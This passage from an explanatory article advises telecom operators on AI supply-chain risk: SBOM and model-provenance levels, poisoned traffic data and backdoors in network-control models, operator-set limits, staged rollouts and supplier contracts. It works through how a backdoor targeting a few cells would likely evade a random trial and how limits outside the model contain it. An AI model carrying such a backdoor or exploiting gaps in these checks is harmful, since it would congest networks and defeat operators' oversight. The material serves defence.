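Suppose the operator requires Level 2 for the rApp. The supplier signs the container, weights and configuration together and provides a record from a controlled build, so its build records reach Level 2. It also checks its 84 software packages against an approved list and monitors them for new vulnerabilities, so its SBOM reaches Level 2. Its development practices reach only Level 1 because, although it has a written policy and reviews some of its code, any engineer can change the release script without approval. The overall level is min(1, 2, 2) = 1, so the operator does not admit the rApp.

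Escalating is sensible here because nothing suggests tampering and the supplier can fix the problem. If the supplier restricts access to the release system and makes a colleague approve each change, its development practices rise to Level 2 and the operator can accept the next release. But if a signature fails, the operator should block that package and get a fresh copy, because it cannot know what else changed.

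In the earlier case, where someone altered the traffic records before the supplier trained the model, the June release would still reach Level 2. Better build systems could raise it to Level 3, but the weights would be just as bad. Chiu recognises that RIC applications can include AI models and that integrity checks should cover more than container images. But the levels set no requirements for training data, the parent model or forecast accuracy. The supplier could reach the top level with an SBOM that omitted the time-series model it had fine-tuned.

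An operator could add a fourth family for the model's history. Level 1 might require the name and publisher of the parent model, and the source and collection period of the training data. Level 2 could add a signed record with the data cleaning steps and hashes of the parent model and datasets. Level 3 would require someone other than the supplier to confirm part of this history, for instance a laboratory that retrained the model from the declared data.

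With the AIBOM described earlier, the rApp would reach Level 2 in this new family. The parent's training data would still be unknown, and even Level 3 would not reveal the altered traffic records, because the laboratory would retrain on the same records. The operator has to manage the remaining risk by limiting what the model can do.

### Limits on what the model may control

ETSI's standard requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. The rApp needs to read hourly load figures and propose which carriers to switch off. If the supplier requested permission to change antenna settings in a later release, Chiu's program would send the request to a person, who could ask the supplier why a forecasting app needs it.

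The operator should set some limits in its own software, where the supplier cannot change them. For example, the software could keep at least one carrier on at every site, allow switch-offs only between midnight and 5 a.m., and turn a carrier back on when the measured load on the others passes 60 per cent. A backdoor might make the model forecast too little load at five busy cells for three hours. If the software checks the measurements every 15 minutes, the congestion lasts about 15 minutes plus the time a carrier takes to restart, even if nobody knows about the backdoor.

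Human approval can be a weak limit. If the rApp proposed 3,000 switch-offs a night and an engineer spent ten seconds on each, the reviews would take more than eight hours, so in practice the engineer would approve them in bulk. Operators would do better to apply routine proposals automatically within fixed limits and send people the unusual ones, such as the first carrier switch-off at a site. According to TelecomTV, an Infosys team built controls of this type at a TM Forum hackathon in October 2026. Its system, tested in a simulated network, stopped autonomous operations that crossed set limits and asked a person to approve the next step.

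Operators can also remove functions they do not use. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. OTel 2.0 inherited Gemma's image-processing weights, and an operator that uses it only to answer questions about standards should block image inputs.

### Staged rollout and rollback

An operator can first run a new model without letting it control anything, and compare the model's forecasts for a few weeks with the actual load and with the current system's forecasts. The operator can then let the model control a small group of cells, and expand the group if service there stays normal.

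This procedure is good at finding general faults. It is poor at finding a targeted backdoor. If an attacker had chosen five of the operator's 10,000 cells, a random trial group of 100 cells would include at least one of the five only about 5 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

Even then, the trigger would have to appear during the trial. A trial can also miss seasonal errors. One run in March would not reveal that a model trained on commuter suburbs fails on the coast in August. An operator can replay last August's traffic through the model before the trial, and should keep monitoring each site separately after the rollout. ETSI recommends watching for sudden and gradual changes in a model's behaviour.

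ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For a faulty June release, this can mean reinstalling the complete May package. But if the fault came from the parent model, the May package and every earlier release built on that parent would have it too, so the operator needs a fallback that is not derived from the same model. For the rApp, the operator can simply leave all the carriers on and pay for the extra electricity. For a model that performs a function the network needs, the operator should keep the older algorithm installed and practise switching to it.

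Monthly releases are too frequent for a full review each time. The operator could check automatically that the parent model's hash, the data supplier and the requested permissions are the same as last month, and test the new weights on its own traffic. Any change in the first three would trigger a full review. The operator should also schedule a full review every year, since small monthly changes add up.

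### Contracts and questions for suppliers

An operator's right to most of this evidence comes from its contract. An article by lawyers at Foley, published on Mondaq, sets out six groups of contract terms for AI products. It is written for manufacturers, but the terms also suit network operators. They cover the contents of the AIBOM, a record of the model's history, updates to both, the supplier's responsibility for their accuracy, similar duties for subcontractors, and the use and preservation of the records as evidence. If a supplier cannot disclose a detail, the lawyers suggest escrow (leaving the information with a third party), an outside security review, or disclosure to a few people under stricter confidentiality.

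Advance notice of changes would be especially useful for the rApp. The supplier would have to tell the operator before changing the parent model or the traffic data, rather than in the notes to a release already in service. It should also promise to report a compromised parent model, dataset or signing key within a fixed time and list the affected releases. Such reports would cover poisoned data that nobody has yet exploited, a gap in the Cyber Resilience Act.

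Duties on subcontractors are harder to arrange. The supplier can use its data licence to require the operator that provides the traffic data to report any alteration it discovers. It cannot impose this duty on the publisher of a free time-series model, so for that model it can only promise to pin the version it used, keep a copy and watch for security warnings.

The lawyers caution that a supplier's own declarations may not be strong enough evidence in a serious lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. The operator should therefore also have the right to audit the supplier, and should keep its own copy of every package, AIBOM and test result.

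There is little public evidence of operators asking suppliers such questions. Telenor's security officer, Terje Jensen, told TelecomTV that the company asks suppliers about vulnerabilities, tests software itself with advanced AI models, and is reviewing its recovery plans. Telenor found vulnerabilities this way, but not all were critical or exploitable. These are sensible precautions against software flaws, but none of the questions Jensen described is about where a supplier's own models come from.

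Guy Lupo of TM Forum asks whether an operator can show where a model came from and what data trained it. In October 2026, TM Forum announced a certification scheme for AI governance with Accenture and ten founding operators, under which operators will be expected to produce evidence that their controls work. TelecomTV's *Governance and assurance key to telco sovereign AI success* reports that only 43 per cent of operators were investing in the governance, audit and assurance capabilities needed to keep AI under their own or national control.

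### Decisions on five products

The joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". This order is also practical, because checking a signature takes seconds and can end the review, whereas a trial takes weeks. The table shows how the evidence applies to five hypothetical products, assuming no law excludes the supplier.

| Product | Evidence | What it controls | Decision |
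|---|---|---|---|
| Load-forecasting rApp, hash mismatch | Weights differ from the signed manifest | Carriers at night | Block |
| Load-forecasting rApp, intact | Level 2, parent declared, parent's data unknown | Carriers at night, within the operator's limits | Accept, with a staged rollout |
| Qwen-based assistant for engineers | Files match Alibaba's release, training data undisclosed | Nothing, and it has no outside connections | Accept |
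| The same assistant as an agent | The same | Can change cell settings | Escalate, and block unless it can use only a short list of reversible commands |
| xApp that selects antenna settings | Signed, but weights encrypted and parent undisclosed | Antennas, several times a second | Escalate |

The decisions on the two versions of the assistant differ, although the evidence is identical, because a backdoor in the weights would be more dangerous in the agent. The version without access can give an engineer bad advice, which the engineer may notice, but the agent could apply that advice before anyone reads it.

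The xApp is the hardest case. No person can approve decisions that it makes several times a second, so the base station has to enforce limits on them. Since the weights are encrypted, the operator could ask the supplier to let an independent laboratory examine them and to tell at least the laboratory which parent model they came from. If the supplier refuses, ETSI's standard still permits the purchase, provided the operator assesses the risk, adds controls and documents its reasons.

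By then the operator should also know how much the xApp would improve the network. It can estimate this by running the xApp for a month without letting it control the network, and comparing its choices with those of the existing algorithm. If the estimated energy saving is 1 per cent, the operator loses little by refusing the model. If it is 15 per cent, the operator has a reason to pay for the laboratory, and the supplier has a reason to cooperate.
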